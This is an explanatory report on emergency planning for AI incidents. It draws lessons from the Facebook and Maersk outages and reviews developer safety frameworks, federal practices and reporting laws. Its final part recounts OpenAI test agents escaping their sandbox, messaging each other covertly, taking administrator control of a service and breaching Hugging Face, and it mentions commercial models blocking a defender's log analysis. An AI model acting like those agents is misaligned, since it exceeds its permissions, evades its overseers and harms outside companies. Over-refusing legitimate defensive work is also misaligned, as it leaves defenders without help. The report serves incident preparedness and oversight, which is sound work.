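These are good reasons to write things down, even for somebody who accepts Eisenhower's view that planning matters most. The most useful notes may differ from those in a typical emergency plan. Newcomers need to know what the exercise found, who promised to fix it and by when, and why the planners rejected the obvious alternatives. If an AI developer's head of security has a friend at another company, the developer should keep that person's number on file, record what the two have agreed to tell each other, and arrange for their deputies to meet.

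## What do cyberattacks and software outages show?

In two well-documented technology failures, companies did best at the parts of the recovery they had rehearsed or already had the means to carry out. They struggled where their backups and repair tools depended on the network that had failed. Surveys of data breaches also link tested response plans to lower costs, but they can't show that the plans caused the savings.

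### Why software is a close comparison

Running an AI service is much like running any large online service. Failures can spread in minutes, and engineers take turns being on call. Unlike people responding to a hurricane, these engineers can often switch off the system causing the problem or restore an earlier version of it.

Software incidents are also common enough for a company to test whether planning helps. Detecting even a large benefit from planning would take about 160 comparable pandemics, which no one will ever observe. A company with ten minor outages a week would have that many incidents in four months. It could give half its on-call teams a new plan and compare how long each half took to restore service. The results would be less informative about rare catastrophes than about everyday faults, and the company might well not publish them.

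### Do tested plans make breaches cheaper?

IBM, which sells security software and services, publishes a yearly survey of what data breaches cost. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average at $4.99 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study at 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*.

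In the survey's 2023 edition, organisations with high levels of incident response planning and testing had breach costs $1.49 million lower than those with low levels or none, and they resolved incidents 54 days faster, according to TechRepublic's *IBM Report*. The cost difference is about a third of that year's average breach cost of $4.45 million.

The figure combines planning with testing, so it doesn't show whether an untested plan saves money. It also doesn't show that planning saves more than technical measures. In the same edition, IBM linked a slightly larger saving, $1.68 million, to DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development.

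Both savings could also come from confounding, since well-run companies tend to do all of these things. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) makes this problem easier to see. It compared 30 factors that might raise or lower the cost of a breach. Response planning was not one of them, but 21 others went with lower costs, including these:

| Practice or tool | Difference from the average cost |
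|---|---|
| DevSecOps | −$227,192 |
| Encryption | −$208,087 |
| Quantum security tools | −$196,951 |
| Employee training | −$192,266 |
| Offensive security testing (hiring people to attack the company's systems) | −$184,109 |
| Chief information security officer | −$113,840 |
| Oversight by the board | −$110,772 |

The row on quantum tools gives the clearest reason to doubt these savings. The tools mainly protect data against future quantum computers, and no quantum computer could break ordinary encryption when these breaches happened. They can hardly have saved much money yet, so the organisations that bought them probably had larger security budgets and more skilled staff. The 21 savings also add up to about $3.8 million, while the average breach costs less than $5 million, so IBM probably counted much of the same advantage many times.

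(These differences look much smaller than the 2023 figures because they compare organisations with the average. When IBM compared high and low users of DevSecOps in 2025, the gap was $1.13 million.)

The link between speed and cost has the same weakness. In the 2026 edition, breaches that organisations identified and contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and those that took longer cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes this difference almost entirely to how fast the organisation acted. But some kinds of breach are slower to find and more expensive. In the 2025 edition, breaches through a supplier lasted 267 days and cost $4.91 million, while breaches caused by employees' mistakes lasted 213 days and cost $3.62 million.

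The survey could also understate the benefit of a good response. It covers only organisations that had a breach, so it leaves out any that caught an intruder before losing data.

Insurers are better placed to settle the question. They ask companies about their plans, exercises and technical controls before selling them a policy, and later see which ones make a claim, so their records include companies that avoided a loss. To learn whether testing a plan matters, an insurer would have to ask about the plan and the tests separately, then compare companies of similar size with similar security budgets.

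### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours, the duration given by Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, had long rehearsed large failures. Facebook (2021) published an account the next day, which describes this sequence:

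1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check spare capacity disconnected the whole backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres.
2. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, stop announcing their own location when they can't reach the data centres. With the backbone gone, they all withdrew at once, so nobody's browser could find Facebook.
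4. Engineers lost their normal remote access, the separate network that was supposed to replace it in an emergency, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.
5. The company sent people to the data centres, where physical security measures slowed them down.

Facebook's rehearsals, called "storms", take a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. None had simulated the loss of the backbone, but Facebook credits them with giving its staff the experience to bring services back gradually once the engineers had got in. Restarting everything at once was dangerous because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. There were no further system-wide failures.

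On the same day, the company smoothly handled a restart it had rehearsed but was slow to get into a locked building without a working network, which it had not rehearsed. Differences in wealth or competence can't explain that contrast, since both tasks fell to the same company, but getting into the building may simply be harder than a careful restart. The evidence also comes from the company itself, which had a reason to mention something that went well.

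A full rehearsal of losing the backbone would have been risky, since it could have caused the outage it simulated. But a discussion of which recovery tools would work without DNS might have been enough to find the worst problem.

Experts interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* put more weight on prevention. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, argued that no single action should be able to do so much damage, and called the company negligent for lacking redundancy and fail-safes. That criticism is fair, because all software has bugs and Facebook had relied on one tool to catch a catastrophic command. (Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024 also suffered from a single faulty change that spread faster than people could stop it.)

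Facebook's infrastructure chief, Santosh Janardhan, judged that better everyday security was worth the delay at the data centres. An AI developer faces the same trade-off. Strict limits on who can access the computers running its models make the models harder to steal, but they could also delay an engineer who needs to shut one down.

### How Maersk recovered from NotPetya

In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to NotPetya, malware that attackers had hidden in an update to software that Maersk used to file its Ukrainian taxes. Adam Banks, then the company's technology chief, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that the malware infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 1,000 of the company's 1,200 applications. Estimates of the cost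 range from about $250 million to $700 million, partly because they count different things.

The worst loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores a company's user accounts and controls who may use what. According to Bekker (2018), Maersk had copies of it on about 150 servers, each able to replace the others. All the copies were on the same network, so the same malware could reach them all. If they had failed independently, even with a 50% chance of losing each one, the chance of losing all 150 would have been about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

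One copy survived because a power cut had taken Maersk's office in Lagos, Nigeria, offline. (Bekker, retelling an account in Wired, places the office in Ghana, but Banks and Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, both say Lagos.) The company flew the copy to Europe and rebuilt its network from it. Banks estimates in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that this saved up to four weeks. Powell says "We were lucky" in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

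Maersk improvised much of the rest:

| What Maersk needed | What it had prepared | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of Active Directory | About 150 linked copies | The copy in Lagos |
| A way to talk | Phones that ran over the company network | Personal phones and WhatsApp groups |
| People to rebuild the systems | An internal team of 2,000 | 10,000 more people from Deloitte and IBM |
| A way to send new software to its offices | Its own network, which Banks had shut down | The networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte |
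| Customs clearance | Computerised filing | Permission from port authorities to file the papers later |

Maersk's relationships and its openness about the attack seem to have helped a good deal. Port authorities let the company move goods for four weeks without customs clearance, and 95% of its containers reached their destinations on time. Banks thinks the authorities would have cooperated less if Maersk had hidden the attack. Maersk was also rich and important enough for Banks to telephone the chief executives of Microsoft and IBM. A smaller company might not have got 10,000 extra workers, even if it had been just as open.

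Maersk's crisis plans dealt with physical assets such as ports and ships. The company had no plan for "the global destruction of all our IT capability", Banks told Computer Weekly. According to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Maersk's procedures for physical emergencies worked far better than its computer recovery, and helped staff prioritize refrigerated cargo. But staff still had to open many containers to find out what was inside, Powell says in SE Radio's *Episode 438 Andy Powell on Lessons Learned from a Major Cyber Attack* (2020).

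Powell, who told Dark Reading that rebuilding the directory took nine days, advises aiming for 24 hours. The most helpful document would probably have been a short one requiring at least one copy of the directory to stay disconnected. But the benefit would have come from the disconnected copy itself, which the Lagos office provided without any plan.

Maersk also later separated its plan for keeping the business running from its plan for restoring computers. Neither part of the old combined plan covered having no computers, so the people planning how to move cargo must now assume that nothing electronic works.

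### Four habits of on-call teams

Software companies have developed their own preparations for failures like these. The simplest is the on-call rota, which names an engineer who must answer alarms at any hour and a deputy in case that engineer doesn't. Banks was at a photo shoot when Maersk's operations centre rang, and he answered on the third attempt. A rota might have saved a few minutes, but NotPetya did its damage in only seven minutes, and shutting down Maersk's network took six to eight hours.

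People on call can therefore limit a failure that unfolds over hours, but a faster one needs automatic containment. Maersk now has software that disconnects a suspicious device before contacting its owner. When related malware reached an employee's computer in Russia in 2018, it infected no other device. This is a single case, and Banks acknowledges that the attack was not identical.

Many software companies also put a single incident commander in charge of each response, an idea borrowed from firefighting. The commander sets priorities and assigns tasks, and leaves the repairs to others. This should stop engineers from making conflicting changes or waiting for each other to decide.

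The Maersk case offers some support for central command. Its crisis system left decisions to the managers of each asset, which made little sense when every asset had lost its computers at once. "I abandoned corporate crisis management," Banks says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. The replacement came from banking, where executives are on call day and night to make decisions for the whole business every few hours. Banks believes the response would have gone more smoothly if Maersk had already worked this way, but that is the opinion of the person who made the change. New York's directive on lead agencies suggests that formally appointing a leader isn't enough.

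Deliberate failure tests have better support. In Google's disaster recovery tests, known as DiRT, staff disable real systems, or act as if they had lost them, to see whether the rest of the company can cope. Facebook runs similar tests, called storms. These tests show directly whether a backup takes over. If Maersk had tried to rebuild its directory on an isolated network without any online copy, it would have discovered that it couldn't.

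These tests cover only failures that somebody thought of, as Facebook found out. They can also cause outages, so starting with a small system at a quiet time is sensible.

After an incident, many teams hold a blameless review, in which staff work out what went wrong on the understanding that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake. Teams do this because they expect people who fear punishment to hide what they know. Facebook's account of its outage similarly identifies the faulty audit tool but not the person responsible for the command.

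Banks's analysis of the Maersk attack shows what a blameless review can find. The day before the attack, an administrator had logged on to the server that ran the tax software, which let NotPetya steal a password with access to almost everything. Banks blames the company's practice of giving administrators permanent access, whereas a review that looked for a culprit might have stopped at the administrator. Banks guesses that temporary access would have cut the number of infected machines from 55,000 to 400 or 500. If that is roughly right, this change would have helped more than any improvement to the response. This one case doesn't prove that blameless reviews reduce incidents in general. A fair test would compare how often the same fault recurs at companies that hold them and at similar companies that don't.

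### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A broken router does not resist repair. NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy online backups, but it still followed a fixed program. An AI agent could keep choosing new actions while engineers tried to stop it, such as looking for another password after they revoked one.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, treat AI agents that act against the systems they run on as a risk beyond ordinary software compromise. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. These rankings are informed opinion, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services.

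Security teams have experience with opponents who adapt, since human hackers also change tactics when someone blocks them. But a hacker usually has to break in, while an AI agent starts with access that the company gave it. The agent may even be able to read the messages in which engineers discuss how to stop it. Maersk's staff turned to WhatsApp because the company's phone system had failed, but an AI developer might need a separate channel even when its usual ones still work.

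The cause of an AI incident may also be harder to find and fix. Facebook traced its outage to one command and one bug, but an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers also can't always confirm a fix by repeating the task once, because a model may behave differently each time. If an agent breaks its limits in one run out of 1,000, and the fix did nothing, 1,000 test runs would still all go well 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

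An AI developer could also lose the tools it needs to respond to an incident, as Facebook did, if its engineers depend on the company's own model to read logs, find faults and write fixes. In a control incident, they may have to switch that model off. The developer could test how well its engineers would manage by running an exercise in which nobody may use the model.

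## What emergency plans do AI developers have?

The leading AI developers publish long safety frameworks, but these mostly cover decisions made before a model is released. The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are closer to an emergency plan. Outsiders know much less about the instructions an engineer would have during an incident.

### What the safety frameworks cover

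In a safety framework, a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Most frameworks work roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses a threshold, such as a model being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.
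2. It tests its models against the threshold, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards.
4. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it halts development or deployment.

This procedure starts with a test result, and the developer usually has days or weeks to decide how to respond. In an emergency, the developer may have to decide within minutes of the event. The frameworks contain some brief commitments for emergencies. Those below come from versions published between 2023 and 2025.

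| Company | Document | What the company wrote about emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | It will write internal procedures for stolen models, severe misuse and pauses in training, and run exercises |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Its safety advisers can review a fast-developing risk urgently, and should call for drills at least once a year |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | It aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with |
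| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Mainly rules for halting development or withholding a release |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | It may alert the authorities, cut off the accounts involved, shut the system down and review the event afterwards |

xAI's list is the most like an emergency plan, because it gives particular actions in a sensible order. But xAI wrote only that it "may" take them. Anthropic promised procedures and exercises without publishing the procedures, so a reader can't tell whether they would work.

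Developers revise these documents often, so a commitment from 2025 may no longer hold. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, concluded in a July 2026 report that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

Newer industry proposals also focus on the period before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before companies deploy them. Such tests might prevent some incidents, but they wouldn't establish how to respond to the rest.

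### Who is in charge, and when does the plan begin?

Several developers have named the people responsible for their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that Anthropic has an officer who makes sure the company designs and carries out its policy properly. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind has a safety council that periodically reviews how its framework is working. The institute couldn't tell which leaders would be responsible at another company.

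These roles are useful, but they mostly involve running a policy over months. An officer who oversees safeguards for the next model may not be able to stop an agent tonight, and the public descriptions of these roles don't show whether the developer also has an engineer on call who can.

It can also be unclear whether an event has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some outside experts thought this meant the models had reached "critical", the most dangerous level in OpenAI's framework. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that a plain reading of the framework suggested they had. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

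The model's capability level matters for how OpenAI should develop its next model, but it shouldn't change how the engineer who sees the break-in responds, because agents inside another company's systems need to be stopped however capable they are. A plan that required experts to classify the model's abilities first would start the response far too late.

### What a rating of published plans can show

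The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on six areas of safety. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh and got a failing grade.

xAI's low grade alongside its fairly concrete list of emergency steps is a reason not to read the index as a measure of incident readiness. The grades also cover matters such as technical research and transparency, and a company could do well on those without ever having rehearsed a shutdown.

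The reviewers also can't judge plans they haven't seen. For the index's late 2025 edition, they used public documents and survey answers from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). A company with a bad grade may have no plan, or a good one that it keeps private. It might even be right to keep parts private, since a hacker or an AI agent with access to the web could use a description of the company's shutdown system to get around it.

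Publishing a plan still has some value because it lets outsiders catch mistakes. A developer could get most of this benefit without publishing the details by letting an independent auditor read the internal plan, watch an unannounced drill and publish how long the engineers took to stop the agents. Outsiders would learn more about the response from that figure than from a grade based on documents.

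### The ten federal practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Their main concern is unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). The agencies add that companies using such agents may also find the practices helpful.

Unlike the developers' frameworks, the practices cover all four components of preparedness:

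| Component | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Document | A control policy with planned responses to particular scenarios; criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses |
| Rehearsal | Drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting |
| Relationships | A channel for outsiders to report incidents; coordination with affected parties; independent auditors; notice to the government |
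| Prepared capacity | Ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly; limits on their access to networks, tools and sensitive information |

The agencies give the most detail on technical controls, making ten recommendations. For example, they recommend that developers let agents connect only to approved addresses where possible, send that traffic through a monitored gateway, and discard each computer after an agent has used it for one task. They also recommend that developers look for places where an agent could leave a copy of its model or keep running unobserved.

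This emphasis on capacity fits the evidence from Hurricane Katrina and Maersk, where plans were of little use without buses or a disconnected backup. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly concentrates on what a system is used for and where, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Limiting these makes an emergency smaller even if the response goes badly.

Some of the agencies' other recommendations address problems that have undermined plans elsewhere. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, which is much more realistic than Alyeska's assumption of calm seas. The reporting channel for outsiders would help a developer whose monitoring fails, because the developer may then first hear of a break-in from its victim.

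The agencies also want developers to build systems that enforce the control policy automatically. That would help against agents that move as fast as NotPetya did, but automatic enforcement can respond only to situations its designers thought of, so people still have to be available to handle the others.

### Monitoring agents with other AI systems

An emergency plan can't begin until someone notices the problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, as telling Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models in tests. They do so because agents produce far more data than people can read. The federal agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone.

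Adding more AI monitors may help less than expected because they can share blind spots. If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, two that fail independently will together miss only 1%, but two that use the same underlying model and have the same blind spots could still miss close to 10%. Maersk's 150 copies of its user directory could also fail together because they were linked. A fixed rule, such as blocking all traffic to unapproved addresses, or a person who reads a random sample of the records would probably add more protection than another copy of the same monitor.

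There is also disagreement about who should check these plans. The agencies recommend independent external auditors. Critics cited by Johnson argue that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small organisations, including METR, and ask why the two companies don't use established incident response firms. A developer can hire both, since a security firm will have practised far more emergencies, while an AI evaluator is more likely to recognise when a model is behaving differently because it is being tested.

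### Who should be able to stop the agents?

The agencies also want developers to have shutdown policies, which state when to take a model or test offline. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

This is good advice for restarting agents. A restart is rarely urgent, and an executive who has to approve it may ask whether the engineers have found the cause. But the advice could do harm if developers read it as a rule that only executives may order a pause. In the Exxon Valdez spill, waiting for permission delayed an urgent response. A developer could avoid this problem by letting the engineer on duty stop the agents at once and requiring an executive to approve the restart.

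A simple calculation shows why the engineer should not have to be sure. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, D the damage that stopping would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

p × D > C

Suppose a real incident would do $10 million of damage in the next hour and a needless shutdown would waste $100,000 of computing time. The engineer should stop the agents whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. At 2%, 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary, but stopping would still be the right decision each time. These numbers are invented, and a shutdown that cuts off hospitals or other customers could cost far more. But an engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will wait until the chance of a real incident seems much higher than 2%, so developers need to state in the shutdown policy that false alarms are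 acceptable.

### Gaps in plans for loss of control

More than a year before the federal practices, RAND published a 61-page report on emergencies in which humans can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found gaps at three stages:

- **Detection.** Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs were. Detection depended on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use.
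- **Escalation.** Developers' frameworks had no consistent approach to raising the alarm, and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Ordinary security tools such as firewalls might not be enough, and containment might fail altogether if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation procedures, train with them regularly and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. They advised governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Their report identifies gaps in current preparations, but it doesn't test whether filling those gaps would improve the response to an incident.

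The federal practices fill some of these gaps. They define a control incident and advise developers to set criteria for recognising one. But the agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so each developer must still create its own. One company might call a break-in minor because nobody was hurt, while another might consider it serious enough to wake its chief executive. If the two had to deal with the same incident, they could spend the first hour working out how serious each thinks it is.

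Responsibility is also unclear when a customer runs the agent. The customer may see the problem first but need the developer to change the model, and the developer may not know what the customer connected it to. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed areas for future work, including clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, and new resources to help developers prepare.

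### What companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

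These exercises include worst-case scenarios, but they seem to be mostly about politics. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. A company needs to prepare for that, and Congress might make better decisions in a crisis if its members already understood the technology. But preparing for questions from Congress doesn't test whether the company can shut down its AI.

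OpenAI told Curi that it holds exercises in which teams discuss and work through scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. This description fits a tabletop exercise, which could reveal, for example, that two managers both think they are in charge. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies may also run technical drills that Curi did not hear about.

The US government has also run tabletop exercises with AI companies. The second exercise in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. Cisco took part in one of the exercises and names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the FBI and the NSA among the other participants. People from these organisations will at least have met, and testing a draft is better than testing a finished plan because a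 draft is easier to change. However, the exercises concerned security incidents involving AI systems, so they may have given companies little practice at stopping their own agents.

None of these accounts includes a measured result, such as how long a team took to contain a simulated incident. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company is getting better at responding.

### What developers must report

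Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of an incident, as distinct from the continuing exchange of safety information that developers also carry on through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Three laws make it compulsory for some developers:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
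|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

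The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives more exact deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

California's definition is narrower than it may sound. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
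- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Suppose the agents that woke the developer at two in the morning entered the other company's server but hurt nobody. The federal agencies would call this a control incident. Under SB 53, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agents had also used the kind of deception described in the last category. A regulator who relied on these reports could therefore miss many of the events that give the best warning of a worse one.

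The reporting deadlines also aren't meant to help with the first hours of a response. A report that arrives after 15 days can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but the incident will usually be over by then. Only the 24-hour rule could plausibly bring in outside help while people are still in danger, and even that would be too slow for an agent that does its damage in minutes.

SB 53 encourages planning more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. The threat of a fine gives the published commitments some force, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague, because a promise of an "appropriate response" is much harder to break than a promise to stop any agent within ten minutes. Regulators could reduce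 this incentive by asking for specific details, such as the result of the latest drill.

### Proposals for a kill switch

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, August 2026) argued that developers should be required to be able to turn their systems off, citing the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill in the House of Representatives that would require this. Curi reports that the idea has support in both parties and from some of the industry, though company executives saw no chance of any AI regulation passing in October. Other members of Congress have proposed pausing advanced AI development or banning superintelligence.

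A kill switch would be a form of prepared capacity, which the reporting laws don't require. But experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Many capable models are already available to download.

The requirement would also need to include a test of the switch. A company could install a switch that stops the main program but misses other programs an agent has started elsewhere, and the company and the government might not notice until they needed the switch. Regular demonstrations on harmless agents would catch some of these failures. Lawmakers would have to decide who may use the switch. If only a government official could order a shutdown, an engineer might again have to wait for permission.

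### Could an engineer use these plans?

A typical safety framework would give an engineer little to act on during a break-in. It describes how the company judges a model's abilities and which committee advises on safeguards, but not which command revokes the agents' passwords. Like the plans Clarke calls "fantasy documents", a framework can satisfy regulators, journalists and investors without helping responders, even if the company means every promise in it.

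The federal practices are much closer to what a responder needs, but most of them have to be done in the months before an incident. The developer still has to turn them into a page of instructions that an on-call engineer can use during one.

Most technology companies keep internal instructions for common failures, and the largest AI developers probably do too. It is harder to guess whether their instructions cover an agent that looks for ways around a shutdown, because few engineers had faced such an agent before 2026.

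## How did AI developers respond to real incidents?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff saw signs of agents breaking their limits on three occasions before the agents broke into another company, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. With a clearer plan, somebody would probably have stopped the agents sooner. But when one of OpenAI's agents got out again in September, a person acknowledged the alarm within 18 minutes, and the agent still ran for another two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed.

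### Six weeks of warnings

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the summer's events and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

The agents that did the damage were taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. For safety, it ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

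The first warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the next emergency did not know about the message board. The team had detected the problem but seems to have lacked a rule about whom to tell. A one-sentence rule might have been enough, such as "report any contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated".

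On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but one likely reason is that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe software, so suspicious activity looks like part of the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm goes off in 90% of real escapes. If it also goes off in 5% of ordinary runs, it multiplies the odds of an escape by 18. But if it goes off in 60% of hacking tests, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5, and a sensible engineer may ignore it. A threshold written in advance can avoid this problem if it is based on an event that should never happen, even in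 a hacking test. Messages between isolated agents, which the staff had already found, would be a good choice.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Their response would have been competent against an outside hacker. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service with the known weakness closed. They also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

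OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again. The responders had repaired the system that the agents attacked and then switched the agents back on. In a control incident, such a repair leaves the source of the problem, the agents' behavior, in place. OpenAI should have set a condition for restarting, such as explaining why the agents had behaved this way and testing the repaired system with a few of them under close watch.

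The leaders also lacked information that others at OpenAI already had. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Failing to act seems to have been the larger problem, because somebody noticed each of these signs at the time.

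### Two companies investigating one attack

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems while looking for answers to their test. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour together. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement before publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company described an attack by a system of AI agents and said it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The two companies could therefore reach each other easily, but this didn't yet help because neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

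OpenAI found out about the incident through an unrelated alarm on Sunday 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, though OpenAI doesn't say when. Once both companies had specific details to compare, they connected the two investigations within a day.

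OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The announcement could easily have taken longer, because the alarm of 19 July might never have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone after the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

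Hugging Face also discovered a gap in its own preparations. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model.

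Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

A simple drill could have revealed this gap, because the commercial models would probably have refused an old attack log too. Hugging Face recovered quickly because hosting open models is its business. A hospital with the same problem might have lost days finding a model and a computer powerful enough to run it.

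### What OpenAI changed

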